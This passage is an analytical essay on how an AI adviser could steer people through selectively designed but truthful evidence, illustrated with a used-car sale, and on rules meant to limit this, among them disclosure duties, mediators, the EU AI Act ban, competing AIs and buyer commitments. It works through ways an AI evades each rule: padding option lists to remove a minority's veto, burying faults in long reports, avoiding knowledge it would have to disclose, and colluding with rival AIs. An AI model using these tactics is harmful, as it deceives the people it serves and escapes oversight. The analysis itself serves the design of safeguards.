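A group can use rules between a bare majority and a veto for everyone to decide whether it has consented. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, September 2026) examines such rules. Each person ranks a list of options and marks the ones she finds acceptable. The rule then returns every option that has society's consent, which may be all of them or none.

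They give three reasons for withholding consent from an option. Too few people may accept it, it may fall too heavily on a minority, or a clearly better option may be available. Their preferred way of combining the first two is the *Approval-Weighted Veto Core*. A group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and

(size of the group) / (number of people who accept the option) > 1 − (share of options that everyone in the group prefers to it).

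Any option that passes has the approval of at least half the voters. A minority of 20 percent that votes together can rule out up to 20/80, or a quarter, of the options, whatever the others do. An added step compares the surviving options in pairs to cover the third reason. If everybody accepts some option, only options that everybody accepts get through.

One of the five datasets used to test the rules covers 319 cases in which people ranked four AI-written answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, a simple majority threshold let through an answer that a united minority should have been able to block. In 52, a rule that protected only minorities let through an answer that fewer than half accepted. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core made neither mistake.

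But the protection depends on the list of options. Suppose two voters accept a proposal and a third would lose heavily from it. If there are three options and she prefers the other two, she can block the proposal, because 1/2 is greater than 1 − 2/3. Now suppose the list also includes three options that she likes even less than the proposal. She prefers only two of the six options to it, and 1/2 is less than 1 − 2/6, so she can no longer block it. An AI that drew up the list could therefore take away her veto by adding options that nobody wants. The pairwise step would still protect her if the list contained an option all three accept, but the AI could leave that option out.

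Dong and colleagues assume that people report their views truthfully, and they take those views as given. In the three-voter example, nobody accepts the proposal before the AI announces the state, and two of the three accept it afterwards. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core would block the proposal if the group voted before the announcement, but would let it through if the group voted afterwards with only the proposal and the status quo on the list. Dong and colleagues also hold that the legitimacy of society's consent depends on how well it respects the input of the people it affects. For the bookkeeper's retirement, those people would include the shopkeeper, but somebody would have to notice that she is affected before anyone could ask for her input.

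## Rules on what the AI must reveal or may know

Voting rules determine whose agreement the AI needs, but they leave it free to choose the evidence. Several proposals restrict that choice instead. In the car sale, buyers who knew the truth about every car would gain 0.3 per offer, while the AI's best signal policy leaves them with 0. The proposed rules can be compared by how much of that 0.3 buyers would recover, what someone would have to check, and how the AI could get around the rule.

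### True claims, with silence allowed

Suppose the AI may stay silent, but any claim it makes must be one it can prove. It knows the condition of every car, and no announced policy binds it. It will prove that each sound car is sound. It has nothing useful to prove about a faulty car, so it stays silent and buyers refuse. They are right to refuse, because the AI is silent about all 70 faulty cars, so a car it is silent about is at most 30 percent likely to be sound. Buyers take the 30 sound cars and gain the full 0.3.

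Economists call the general argument *unraveling* and trace it to papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes it as a chain that starts with whoever has the best news. Say five sellers own cars worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a buyer pays whatever she expects a car to be worth. If all five said nothing, she would pay 3 for any of them, so the sellers of the two best cars do better by proving what theirs are worth. The remaining three cars are worth 2 on average, so the owner of the 3 proves its value too. The last two are worth 1.5 on average, so the owner of the 2 does the same. Only the owner of the worst car is still silent, and the buyer can infer that it is worth 1.

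The chain of disclosure needs a buyer who can respond to small differences in quality. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that when the buyer can only buy or refuse, a seller with a good product may not mind having it grouped with worse ones. If the prior probability that a car is good is 0.6, the AI could stay silent and sell every car, and buyers would gain 0.2 instead of the 0.6 they would gain with full information.

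Ali and colleagues list three other obstacles. The receiver may not know whether the sender has any evidence, proof may be costly, and the receiver may be naive about silence. In the car sale, the first obstacle cuts buyers' gain to 0.15 if the AI has proof for only half of the sound cars, because buyers can't tell the other half from the faulty ones. Experiments show that people read too little into silence, but this does no harm in the car sale, because a buyer who ignores silence keeps her prior of 0.3 and refuses anyway. Unraveling can also fail when the sender doesn't know what the audience wants, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog notes. For example, a seller who can't tell whether a customer wants a fast car or a quiet one may prefer not to mention the engine.

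The rule is fairly easy to enforce because an inspector only has to look at the claims the AI makes. But the AI can get around it by choosing what to find out. It could publicly adopt a test that every sound car and three in seven faulty ones pass, learn only the result, and then prove it. Buyers again accept 60 cars and gain nothing. Ali and colleagues credit this point to Kamenica and Gentzkow, whose sender picks a test before learning anything and then needs to make only true statements.

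### No random or vague signals

Under its best policy, the AI picks three in every seven faulty cars at random and reports them as "good". If a rule banned random signals and cars came in only two conditions, the AI would have to treat all the faulty ones alike. It would sell nothing if it called them all "good", so it would call none of them "good" and sell the 30 sound cars, which again gives buyers 0.3.

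Real cars have many different faults. Suppose 30 of the 70 faulty cars have only a bad gearbox, and the other 40 have bad engines or brakes. The AI says "the engine and brakes are sound" whenever that is true. It is true of 60 cars, half of them faulty, so buyers accept all 60 and gain nothing. The AI has used no randomness, and its statement doesn't sound vague.

The AI doesn't need commitment either. It can't make the claim about a car with bad brakes, because that would be false. It could add that a sound car's gearbox works, but it would gain nothing, since the car sells anyway. Titova and Zhang prove that when the receiver has two choices and the state can vary continuously, a sender limited to true statements can do as well as one with full commitment. If the list of possible faults is finite, the sender comes close. In the car sale, if no single fault accounted for more than 1 percent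 of cars, the AI would fall short of its 60 sales by less than one car in 100.

The method works even if all faults are identical, as long as each car has some irrelevant label. The AI could make a list of 60 registration numbers, covering every sound car and 30 of the faulty ones, and truthfully tell a buyer whether her car is on it.

When a customer has more than two choices, the seller's most profitable statement can look very odd. In an example from Titova and Zhang, quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 48. A customer places a small order if she expects a quality of at least 16 and a large one if she expects at least 32. The seller earns 1 from a small order and 3 from a large one. It earns the most by telling some customers that the quality is "either between 8 and 11 or above 21". The average quality in that group is exactly 32, so they place large orders. A regulator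 could easily forbid a statement like that, but would find it much harder to forbid a true remark about engines and brakes.

A stricter version would make the AI either state a car's exact condition or say nothing. This works if the AI cannot commit in advance to what it will disclose. If buyers accepted cars the AI said nothing about, it would stay silent about every faulty car, and buyers would stop accepting them. An AI that can commit could still bind itself to state the condition of the 40 cars with bad engines or brakes and stay silent about the rest. Each of the remaining cars would then have an even chance of being sound, and the AI would sell 60 again.

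### Disclosure of everything that matters

In medicine, doctors are the better-informed party and must tell patients about the risks of treatment. Under an older professional standard, they had to disclose only what responsible doctors normally disclosed. Many courts have since moved to a patient-based standard, which requires doctors to disclose any *material* risk, meaning one that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant.

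The UK Supreme Court adopted a version of this in 2015, in a case brought by Nadine Montgomery. She had diabetes, which gave her a 9 or 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor didn't tell her, partly because the doctor thought women who knew of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The court held that the doctor should have warned her. It allowed exceptions for emergencies and for cases where disclosure would seriously damage the patient's health.

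The EU AI Act has a similar standard for people who take part in real-world tests of AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text. Participants must agree freely, after learning every aspect of the test that is relevant to their decision. The standard applies only to such tests, not to offers that an AI makes in the ordinary course of business.

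Philosophers disagree about whether withholding a true fact undermines consent. On one view, people consent only to what they understand they are getting, so a buyer who would have refused a car if she had known about its faulty gearbox never agreed to buy it. On another, silence is wrong only where there is a duty to speak. Shops rarely tell customers that a rival is cheaper, and few people think this makes the sale void. The car buyer also knows that half the cars reported as "good" are faulty, so she understands the gamble she is taking.

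One test would void a purchase if the buyer would have refused it knowing what the other party knew. This is more plausible than a test that assumes full knowledge, which would void every purchase that turned out badly, even when nobody could have foreseen the problem. Under the AI's best policy, the more plausible test would void all 30 purchases of faulty cars.

Definitions of manipulation tend to leave out this kind of selection. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) contrast rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, with manipulation, which exploits biases or misrepresents information. An AI that reports genuine inspection results under a published policy neither exploits biases nor misrepresents information. El-Sayed and colleagues recognise that rational persuasion can still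 cause harm when people lack important information. In their example, good arguments persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, but the person doesn't know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. One remedy they discuss is software that classifies messages as manipulative, but it would probably not flag a true inspection report.

A duty to disclose every material fact gives the car buyer her 0.3. It also helps buyers whom a right to silence would not. Those who believe whatever they hear are safe, and those with a prior of 0.6 get the full 0.6, because nobody has to infer anything from omissions.

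The AI can comply by telling people too much. Suppose it gives a buyer a report of several thousand pages that mentions any fault somewhere, and she has time to read only part of it. If she would find one fault in ten, she discovers 7 of the 70 faulty cars. Only 30 of the other 93 cars are sound, a probability of about 0.32, so she refuses to buy and gains nothing. The AI would prefer a shorter report, in which she finds the fault four times in seven. She then rejects 40 faulty cars, accepts the remaining 60 cars and breaks even. By choosing the report's length, the AI can influence her decision as it would with a signal policy, even though it has disclosed everything. In Montgomery's case, the court held that doctors do not meet their duty by bombarding patients with technical information they can't be expected to grasp.

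Omissions are also harder to police than false claims, because an inspector has to find out what the AI knew. The AI may deliberately avoid learning things it would have to disclose, so a duty to disclose does little without a duty to investigate. In "Bayesian Persuasion", a prosecutor who must disclose everything he finds still doubles his convictions by choosing how to investigate.

### Limits on what the AI can learn

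A regulator could try to reduce an AI's power over buyers by limiting what it knows about the cars. *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion* (Ichihashi, 2019) studies a regulator that caps how much the sender can learn. The sender may then use any signal no more informative than the cap, and the receiver chooses between two actions.

If the sender wants acceptance in every state, no cap on its information helps the receiver. Suppose the regulator allows the AI only one inspection, which 20 of the 30 sound cars and 5 of the 70 faulty ones pass. If the AI passed on the results unchanged, buyers would gain 0.15. But it will also report "good" for 3 in 11 of the cars that failed, adding about 3 sound cars and 18 faulty ones. It then sells about 45 cars, instead of the 60 it would sell without the cap, and buyers gain nothing. Whenever a "good" report would make buyers more confident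 than they need to be to buy, the AI can add more faulty cars, however little it knows. Ichihashi also proves that when there are only two states, a cap can't help the receiver even if she has more than two choices.

A cap on what the AI may know can help the human when their interests partly match. One of Ichihashi's examples has three equally likely states, which could be a sound, a worn and a dangerous car. The buyer gains 1 from a sound car and loses 1 on either of the others. The AI gains 1 from selling a sound or worn car but loses 1 on a dangerous one, perhaps because it has to pay for accidents. If it can tell all three apart, it recommends the sound and worn cars, and the buyer gains 0 on average. If it can learn only whether a car is sound, it has no reason to recommend the others, because half are worn and half are dangerous, and selling them gains it nothing on average. The buyer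 then gains 1/3 on average, which is the most she could get with full information.

In another example, a product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from −3 to 2. The seller earns 2 from a sale and cares about the buyer's gain or loss as much as the buyer does. With full information, the seller recommends anything worth more than −2, and the buyer's average gain is 0. If the seller can learn only whether the value is above −1, the buyer's average gain is 0.3, out of a possible 0.4. Ichihashi shows that whenever a cap on the sender's information can help the receiver, the best cap is the signal policy the receiver would choose if she were persuading the sender.

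Limits on what the AI knows about the buyer can help even if the AI aims to make every sale. Suppose half of all buyers would lose 1 on a faulty car and the other, more cautious half would lose 9. If the AI knows which group a buyer belongs to, neither group gains on average. If it can't tell them apart, it does best by reporting "good" for only one faulty car in 21, which is enough to persuade the cautious buyers. It then sells to everyone a third of the time. Weaker evidence would persuade only the less cautious half, who would buy 60 percent of the time, for 30 percent overall. Cautious buyers still break even, but the others now gain about 0.27, nearly all of the missing 0.3.

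This lasts only while more than four-ninths of buyers are cautious, and an AI that can guess buyers' circumstances from their browsing history will soon sort them. The law sometimes protects this kind of ignorance. Ali and colleagues mention a 2008 US law that bars health insurers from basing contracts on genetic test results.

### A mediator who adds noise

Another proposal is to put a mediator between the AI and the human. In Kosenko's *Mediated Persuasion* (2020), a sender designs the evidence, a mediator can add noise to it, and a receiver sees only the result. Adding the mediator never benefits the sender but may benefit the receiver.

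Simple noise does nothing for the car buyer. If a mediator turned one "bad" report in ten into "good", the AI would call fewer faulty cars "good" itself, and it would still sell 60. A mediator with three labels can do better. Suppose the AI may report only "good" or "bad", and the mediator then labels each car at random, at rates everybody knows. A "good" report earns the top label 40 percent of the time and the middle label otherwise. A "bad" report earns the middle label 18 times in 70 and the bottom label otherwise. If the AI reports honestly, the labels come out like this:

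| | Top label | Middle label | Bottom label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 sound cars | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| 70 faulty cars | 0 | 18 | 52 |

Buyers accept cars with the top or middle label, so the AI sells 48 cars. The 12 with the top label are all sound, and buyers gain 0.12 per offer.

The AI has no better policy. The mediator has already put as many faulty cars under the middle label as buyers will accept. If the AI called one more faulty car "good", the chance that a middle-label car was sound would fall below one half, and the AI would lose all 36 of those sales. It could swap the meanings of its two reports, but then it would sell at most about 45 cars. The cap on the AI's knowledge failed because the AI could blur its evidence after the regulator had acted, but it cannot do that here because the mediator acts last.

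The scheme fails if the AI can reach the buyer directly. It also needs a mediator who knows the odds and the stakes, sticks to the announced rates and has no interest in the sale. A mediator with evidence of its own might do more, but *Mediated (Anti)Persuasive Communication* (Murra-Anton and Serrano, 2023) finds that such evidence helps the receiver only if its "autarky value", a measure of accuracy, is above zero.

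### The European ban on manipulation

The EU AI Act already prohibits some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act also prohibits systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.

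Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 allow "lawful persuasion". Privacy World's *The European Commission’s Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes this as persuasion that is transparent and respects individual autonomy. It adds that the guidelines could be read as permitting manipulation that nobody intends to be harmful.

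An AI that publishes its signal policy and follows it would probably be persuading lawfully, even though it takes the buyer's whole gain. The ban is more likely to cover practices that leave people worse off than if they had refused the offer, such as passing off ten copies of one inspection as the work of ten inspectors. Even then, someone would have to show significant harm, and a small loss on each of a million purchases might not qualify.

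These bans have applied since February 2025. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* reports no known formal enforcement action under them as of about the middle of 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 kept the ban on manipulation and added others, including one on AI-generated intimate images of people who have not given informed consent. That ban applies from 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

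Since August, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The first test of these powers concerns safety incidents at AI laboratories, not persuasion. The Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about those incidents in November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

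### How much each rule gives back

| Rule | Buyer's gain per offer if the AI can't evade the rule | What someone has to check | How the AI can bring the gain back to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims only, silence allowed | 0.3 | The claims the AI makes | Choose a weak test, or make true claims that cover only some faults |
| No random or vague signals | 0.3 | Whether each statement is specific enough | Make precise claims that cover only some faults |
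| Disclosure of every material fact | 0.3 | What the AI knew and left out | Choose a weak test, or bury the fault in a long report |
| Limits on what the AI learns about the car | 0 | The AI's data and tests | No need, since the gain is already 0 |
| A mediator with three labels | 0.12 | The mediator's rates and independence | Contact buyers directly |

Each rule that can return the full 0.3 fails when the AI chooses the test, the categories or the layout of the report. A regulator could set all three by requiring the same thorough inspection for every car and a one-line result that counts any serious fault. This is feasible for used cars because mechanics already know what tends to go wrong with them. If an AI proposed a new kind of medical treatment that it understood better than any doctor, the regulator might have to ask the AI which facts were material.

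## Competing advisers and stricter acceptance rules

A patient who is offered a new treatment by an AI, and can't tell which facts about it matter, could ask a second AI. The second AI would need to be as well informed as the first and have a reason to point out what the first leaves out. This would not require restricting what either AI tells the patient.

### A second AI that wants a refusal

Suppose a rival AI also knows the condition of every car and gains 1 whenever the buyer refuses. Both AIs publish their signal policies at the same time, and the buyer sees both results before she decides.

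Under its best policy, the first AI reports "good" for 30 sound cars and 30 faulty ones. Suppose the rival proves that just one of those 60 cars is sound. Each of the other 59 then has only a 29 in 59 chance of being sound, or about 0.49, so the buyer refuses those 59 and sales fall from 60 to 1. The first AI can restore an even chance by exposing one faulty car, and the buyer will then accept the remaining cars. The rival then proves another car sound. One of the AIs always has a reason to reveal more until the buyer knows the condition of every car. She buys the 30 sound ones and gains the full 0.3.

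Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) give a general test for such cases in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*. The test uses a graph of each adviser's payoff against the buyer's posterior, together with the graph's concave envelope. An adviser has nothing to gain by revealing more where its graph touches the envelope. With two or more advisers, a set of posteriors that averages to the prior can arise in equilibrium exactly when every adviser's graph touches its envelope at every posterior in the set. The first AI's graph touches at 0 and from 0.5 upwards, and the rival's touches below 0.5 and at 1. Both graphs touch only at 0 and 1, so the buyer always ends up certain.

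A second adviser protects the buyer when it wants something different from the first. If both AIs want a sale, the second may add nothing. Both graphs then touch at 0 and 0.5, so both AIs can use the policy that sells 60 cars. Complete honesty is also an equilibrium, because neither AI can hide what the other reveals, but both prefer the one that sells 60 cars.

More generally, *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) finds that competition can either increase or reduce the information people get. It also shows that competing senders never reveal strictly less than colluding ones would, whatever their preferences, if and only if each can bring about on its own any outcome more informative than what the others reveal.

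The rival in the car sale had this power because it could tailor its proofs to the first AI's reports. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) shows that opposed senders also reveal everything when each runs its own independent tests, as long as there are two states and the senders care what the receiver believes. This is partly because the first AI can guarantee itself 30 sales by telling the whole truth, and the rival can hold it to 30 by doing the same. But if each side has only a few crude tests to choose from, opposition can reduce what the receiver learns.

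Competition can also make sellers of different products more honest. Suppose two AIs each sell their own cars, and a buyer will take at most one. If both use the 60-car policy and she picks at random when both report "good", each makes 42 sales per 100 buyers. If one AI stops reporting "good" for one of the 30 faulty cars it had reported that way, its reports become slightly more believable than the other's. The buyer then chooses its car whenever both report "good", and it makes 59 sales. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that such sellers reveal more as their number grows, approaching full disclosure.

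Opposed advisers may gain more by cooperating. If the rival gains only 0.5 from each refusal, it loses 15 per 100 cars by staying silent, while the first AI gains 30. If the first AI paid the rival 20 to stay silent, both would be better off and the buyer would be left with nothing. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the buyer can take in everything she is shown without effort, so in their model neither AI can obscure the other's information by overwhelming her with its own.

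### Biases that cancel out

Real advisers are seldom exact opposites. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask what a person can expect from several AIs that each want something different from what she wants. Their condition is that some weighted mix of the AIs' payoffs comes close to hers. Write u(a, y) for her payoff from action a in state y, and U₁ to Uₖ for the payoffs of k AIs. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

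|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. The set of all such mixes is the *convex hull* of the AIs' payoffs, and ε measures how far outside it she is.

In their example, a doctor consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Each AI's payoff is higher if the patient recovers, and also if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. If every company has an AI, each prescription benefits exactly one sponsor, so the sponsors' gains add up to a constant, and the average of the AIs' payoffs matches the doctor's.

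The same can happen in the car sale. Suppose two AIs care about the buyer, but AI A also gets 2 whenever she accepts and AI B gets 2 whenever she refuses.

| | She accepts a sound car | She accepts a faulty car | She refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| AI A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| AI B | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Average of A and B | 2 | 0 | 1 |

AI A always favors a sale and AI B never does, but the average of their payoffs is the buyer's payoff plus 1, so ε is 0. If A were her only adviser, the buyer would buy 60 cars and gain nothing.

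With both AIs, that outcome is not stable, because B would switch to telling the truth. Over 100 cars, the outcome gives A 120 and B 80, while complete honesty would give A 90 and B 170. Collina and colleagues' proof generalizes this comparison. In equilibrium, no AI gains by switching to complete honesty, and the result is the same whichever AI switches, because she acts on the truth whoever supplies it. The weighted average of the AIs' payoffs is therefore at least as high as it would be under honesty. Since that average follows her own payoff to within ε, she can't be more than 2ε worse off than with a perfectly aligned AI. Such weights must exist, but nobody has to know them.

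This guarantee holds in every equilibrium, provided a perfectly aligned AI could lead her to her best action. Collina and colleagues don't need that condition if she tries out all the AIs and then consults only the one that serves her best. That version assumes that an AI's payoff still depends on her action when she doesn't choose to consult it.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The pure seller and its pure opponent fail it but still reveal everything. They fail it because neither one's payoff depends on whether a car is sound, so no mix of their payoffs does either.

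### How likely the biases are to cancel

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of AIs can match a person better than any single AI in it. They had a language model score 1,000 ethical scenarios under 100 rewordings of one prompt, and treated its scores under the original prompt as the human's. The best mix had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single version. For film ratings, where the target was real viewers' average rating, the reduction was about 75 percent, but a plain average did worse than the best single version. In opinion polls, mixes of nine models also matched individual respondents better than any one model.

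These results measure the average error in models' stated scores, whereas the theorem depends on the largest gap in any relevant outcome and on what the AIs actually pursue.

A smaller test computed equilibria for games with three to nine actions and up to six AIs. The simulated user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. In most cases, adding a second AI significantly improved the user's outcome.

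Using several AIs cancels out their errors only if those errors differ. Collina and colleagues consider AIs whose payoffs equal the user's on average but contain independent random errors. By their formula, the car buyer would need about 450 such AIs for the theorem to guarantee her any part of her 0.3 with 95 percent confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer might be enough. But a handful of companies train today's leading models on much the same data, so the models' errors are unlikely to be independent. If ten AIs all had AI A's payoffs, every mix of those payoffs would contain the same bias, and all ten could settle on the 60-car policy. The buyer would be even worse off if she took their agreement for independent confirmation.

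The AIs may also fail to reach an equilibrium. A single sender can find its best policy quickly with linear programming, a standard method. Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multi-Sender Persuasion* that finding a sender's best reply to even one other sender is NP-hard when there are many states and actions, so no known method is fast in every case. Each message from the other sender leaves the receiver with a different belief, and the sender has to design one policy that works for all of those beliefs. Finding an equilibrium is also intractable in general, under standard assumptions.

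Hossain and colleagues then used neural networks to search for policies that no sender could improve by a small change. Some of the policies they found were better for all the senders than full revelation. AIs that adjust their policies step by step might therefore settle on an arrangement that suits them and withholds some information from the human.

### Announcing a higher bar

A user can also improve her position by changing how she decides. Collina and colleagues show that weaker conditions are enough if she commits to reporting her beliefs honestly and choosing partly at random, favoring better options without always taking the best one. Small differences in what the AIs tell her then make only small differences to what she does.

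A simpler rule works when there is only one AI. Suppose the car buyer announces that she will buy a car only if it is at least 75 percent likely to be sound, and the AI believes her. The AI's best policy is then to report "good" for the 30 sound cars and only 10 faulty ones. She buys 40 percent of the cars instead of 60 percent, but her expected gain rises from 0 to 0.2.

For any bar t of 0.5 or more, she accepts 0.3/t of the time, and each acceptance is worth 2t − 1 to her. Her gain per offer is

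0.3 × (2t − 1)/t = 0.6 − 0.3/t.

At a bar of 0.9 this is about 0.27, and it approaches 0.3 as the bar nears 1. A buyer who moves only halfway towards the correct posterior gets a similar benefit by accident, because in effect she accepts only when the correct posterior is at least 0.7.

The rule is hard to keep. Suppose the AI ignores the buyer's announcement and reports "good" for 29 faulty cars. Buying a "good" car is then still worth slightly more to her than refusing. If the AI expects her to give in, it will use this policy, and she will gain almost nothing. To change its behavior, she has to be bound to her rule before it chooses its policy. If the AI has already bound itself to the 60-car policy, a strict rule gains her nothing, and if both bind themselves at the same time, no cars are sold.

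She might bind herself to her rule by handing the decision to purchasing software or a committee with fixed instructions. A reputation for keeping the rule could also bind her. Suppose the AI permanently returns to weak evidence once she breaks the rule. The most tempting offer it can make has a posterior just under 0.75, and accepting it would gain her almost 0.5 immediately. Keeping the rule gains her 0.2 on every later offer, so she does better to refuse if she values each offer at least 71 percent as much as the one before.

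If the AI must use the same signal policy for all buyers, not all of them have to be strict. Evidence that meets a bar of 0.75 lets the AI sell to everyone 40 percent of the time, while weaker evidence lets it sell only to the lenient buyers, 60 percent of the time. Once a third of buyers insist on 0.75, the AI does at least as well by satisfying them. The lenient buyers then also gain 0.2 without promising anything, so each buyer has a reason to let others be strict.

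A bar can also be so high that the AI stops making offers. If each offer costs the AI 0.4 of the value of a sale, it needs at least 40 sales per 100 offers to break even. Any bar above 0.75 yields fewer, so the AI makes no offers and the buyer gets nothing. If she thinks the cost is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, a bar of 0.75 gains her 0.2 in either case, while a bar of 1 gains her 0.3 only if the cost is 0.2, which averages 0.15.

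Nor should she apply the rule to an independent mechanic's evidence, because, like under-reaction, it would only make her miss cars worth buying.

### The option to check

A buyer who can pay for her own inspection may not need a promise. Suppose that after the AI's report she can pay c, below 0.5, to learn the car's true condition. If she checks, she buys only when the car is sound, so at posterior q she expects q − c. If she buys without checking, she expects 2q − 1. She therefore prefers to check when q is between c and 1 − c, and buys without checking only when q is above 1 − c.

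A check would stop her from buying a faulty car, so the AI does better if she doesn't check. Its best policy raises her posterior to exactly 1 − c, where she is just willing to buy without checking.

| Price of a check | Posterior after "good" | Offers she accepts | Her gain per offer | Her gain if the AI showed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 33% | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
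| 0.4 | 0.6 | 50% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.5 | 60% | 0 | 0 |

She doesn't pay for a check in any row. Being able to check has the same effect as a bar of 1 − c, but here she isn't tempted to break her rule, because at a lower posterior she would rather check. The AI gains by making its offers hard to inspect. Raising the price of a check from 0.1 to 0.5 would increase its sales from 33 to 60. For an offer that no human can evaluate, the price is in effect unlimited.

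Most real checks are less conclusive. In Liao (2020), *Identification and Estimation of A Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, people hear a persuader's signal and then decide how much more to find out, as a car buyer does on a test drive. Reducing their uncertainty further takes more effort. Liao points out that this research limits persuasion, but the limit may be loose. Liao's estimates for the 2000 US presidential election imply that Fox News gave voters very little information but still shifted the vote by a significant margin. That conclusion depends on the model's assumptions about how voters form and update their beliefs.

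Outside information can even leave people worse off. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* identifies settings in which a receiver loses from having better outside information, or more senders, because the senders then reveal less. This can happen in the car sale if proof is expensive. Suppose the AI can only prove that a car is sound or stay silent, and each proof costs it half of what it earns from a sale. It will provide proof for every sound car, and buyers gain 0.3. If buyers also have a free mechanic who recognizes 60 percent of sound cars and can't judge the rest, the AI earns more by proving nothing and selling only the 18 cars the mechanic recognizes. The buyers' gain then falls to 0.18.

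What the buyer knows already can help her in the same way as a check, provided the AI doesn't know it too.

### Trials and the right to reverse

A weak right to undo an acceptance can leave buyers no better off. Suppose a buyer can return a faulty car and lose 0.5 in fees and trouble instead of 1. She now accepts if the probability that the car is sound is at least one third. The AI responds with weaker evidence, reporting "good" for all 30 sound cars and 60 faulty ones. Buyers gain 30 on the sound cars and lose 30 on the faulty ones, so they again break even, and 90 percent of them accept.

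Returns start to help her when each one costs less than 3/7, or about 0.43. Below that cost, she would accept every car on her prior alone, so the AI can't reduce her gain any further. She gains 0.125 per offer if a return costs 0.25, and 0.3 if it is free.

These figures assume that the AI counts a returned car as a success. If it has to give back what it earned on a returned car, it has no reason to recommend a faulty one that will come back. But the buyer has to notice the fault in time. If she finds only half of the faults, she gains nothing overall, even if returns are free. The AI again reports "good" for 60 faulty cars, she returns 30, and her losses on the 30 she keeps cancel her gain from the sound ones.

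A trial period is like a check that takes the effort of trying the offer out. Neither a trial nor a right of return helps much against harm that appears years later, such as a slow side effect of a treatment.

In a series of offers, a right to reverse has to restore what the person gave up. The shopkeeper who moved her accounts to the AI's system could leave, but it would cost her 5. If the first contract had required the AI to pay for restoring her old arrangements, she could have refused its later charge of 4 and kept the 2 she had saved.

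### Learning facts that shouldn't matter

People sometimes know in advance that irrelevant information will sway them. In *Acquiring irrelevant information as a commitment*, Kitano and Yanagita (2026) study a voter who wants to judge a candidate only on policy but expects to react to scandals later as well. She can choose what she learns now, but she will later receive more information from a source she can't control, such as a social media feed, and she prepares for the worst it could contain.

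Avoiding all news about scandals can protect a voter less from a hostile source than learning the facts in advance. Suppose that approving a candidate with good policies is worth 1 to her today, but her future self will add 0.5 for a clean record and subtract 2 for a scandal. Of 100 candidates with good policies, 50 have a scandal. If she knows nothing about their records, a hostile source can group those 50 with 33 who have clean records. Her future self then sees a 60 percent chance of scandal for each candidate in the group and, in the worst case, rejects all 83. If she had already learned the facts, she would have rejected only the 50.

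The hostile source uses the same method as the AI that mixed faulty cars with sound ones, and the method works only while the voter is uncertain. Kitano and Yanagita prove that if the voter would later judge a scandal to outweigh a good policy, the safest plan must distinguish candidates with good policies and a scandal from those with good policies and no scandal. If she would also judge a clean record to outweigh a bad policy, learning only about scandals is enough to get her the best possible worst-case result.

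The result is purely theoretical and concerns the worst case. It also requires a source that will give her the irrelevant facts accurately. A car buyer who is easily swayed by low mileage could apply it by looking up the mileage herself before the AI hints at it.
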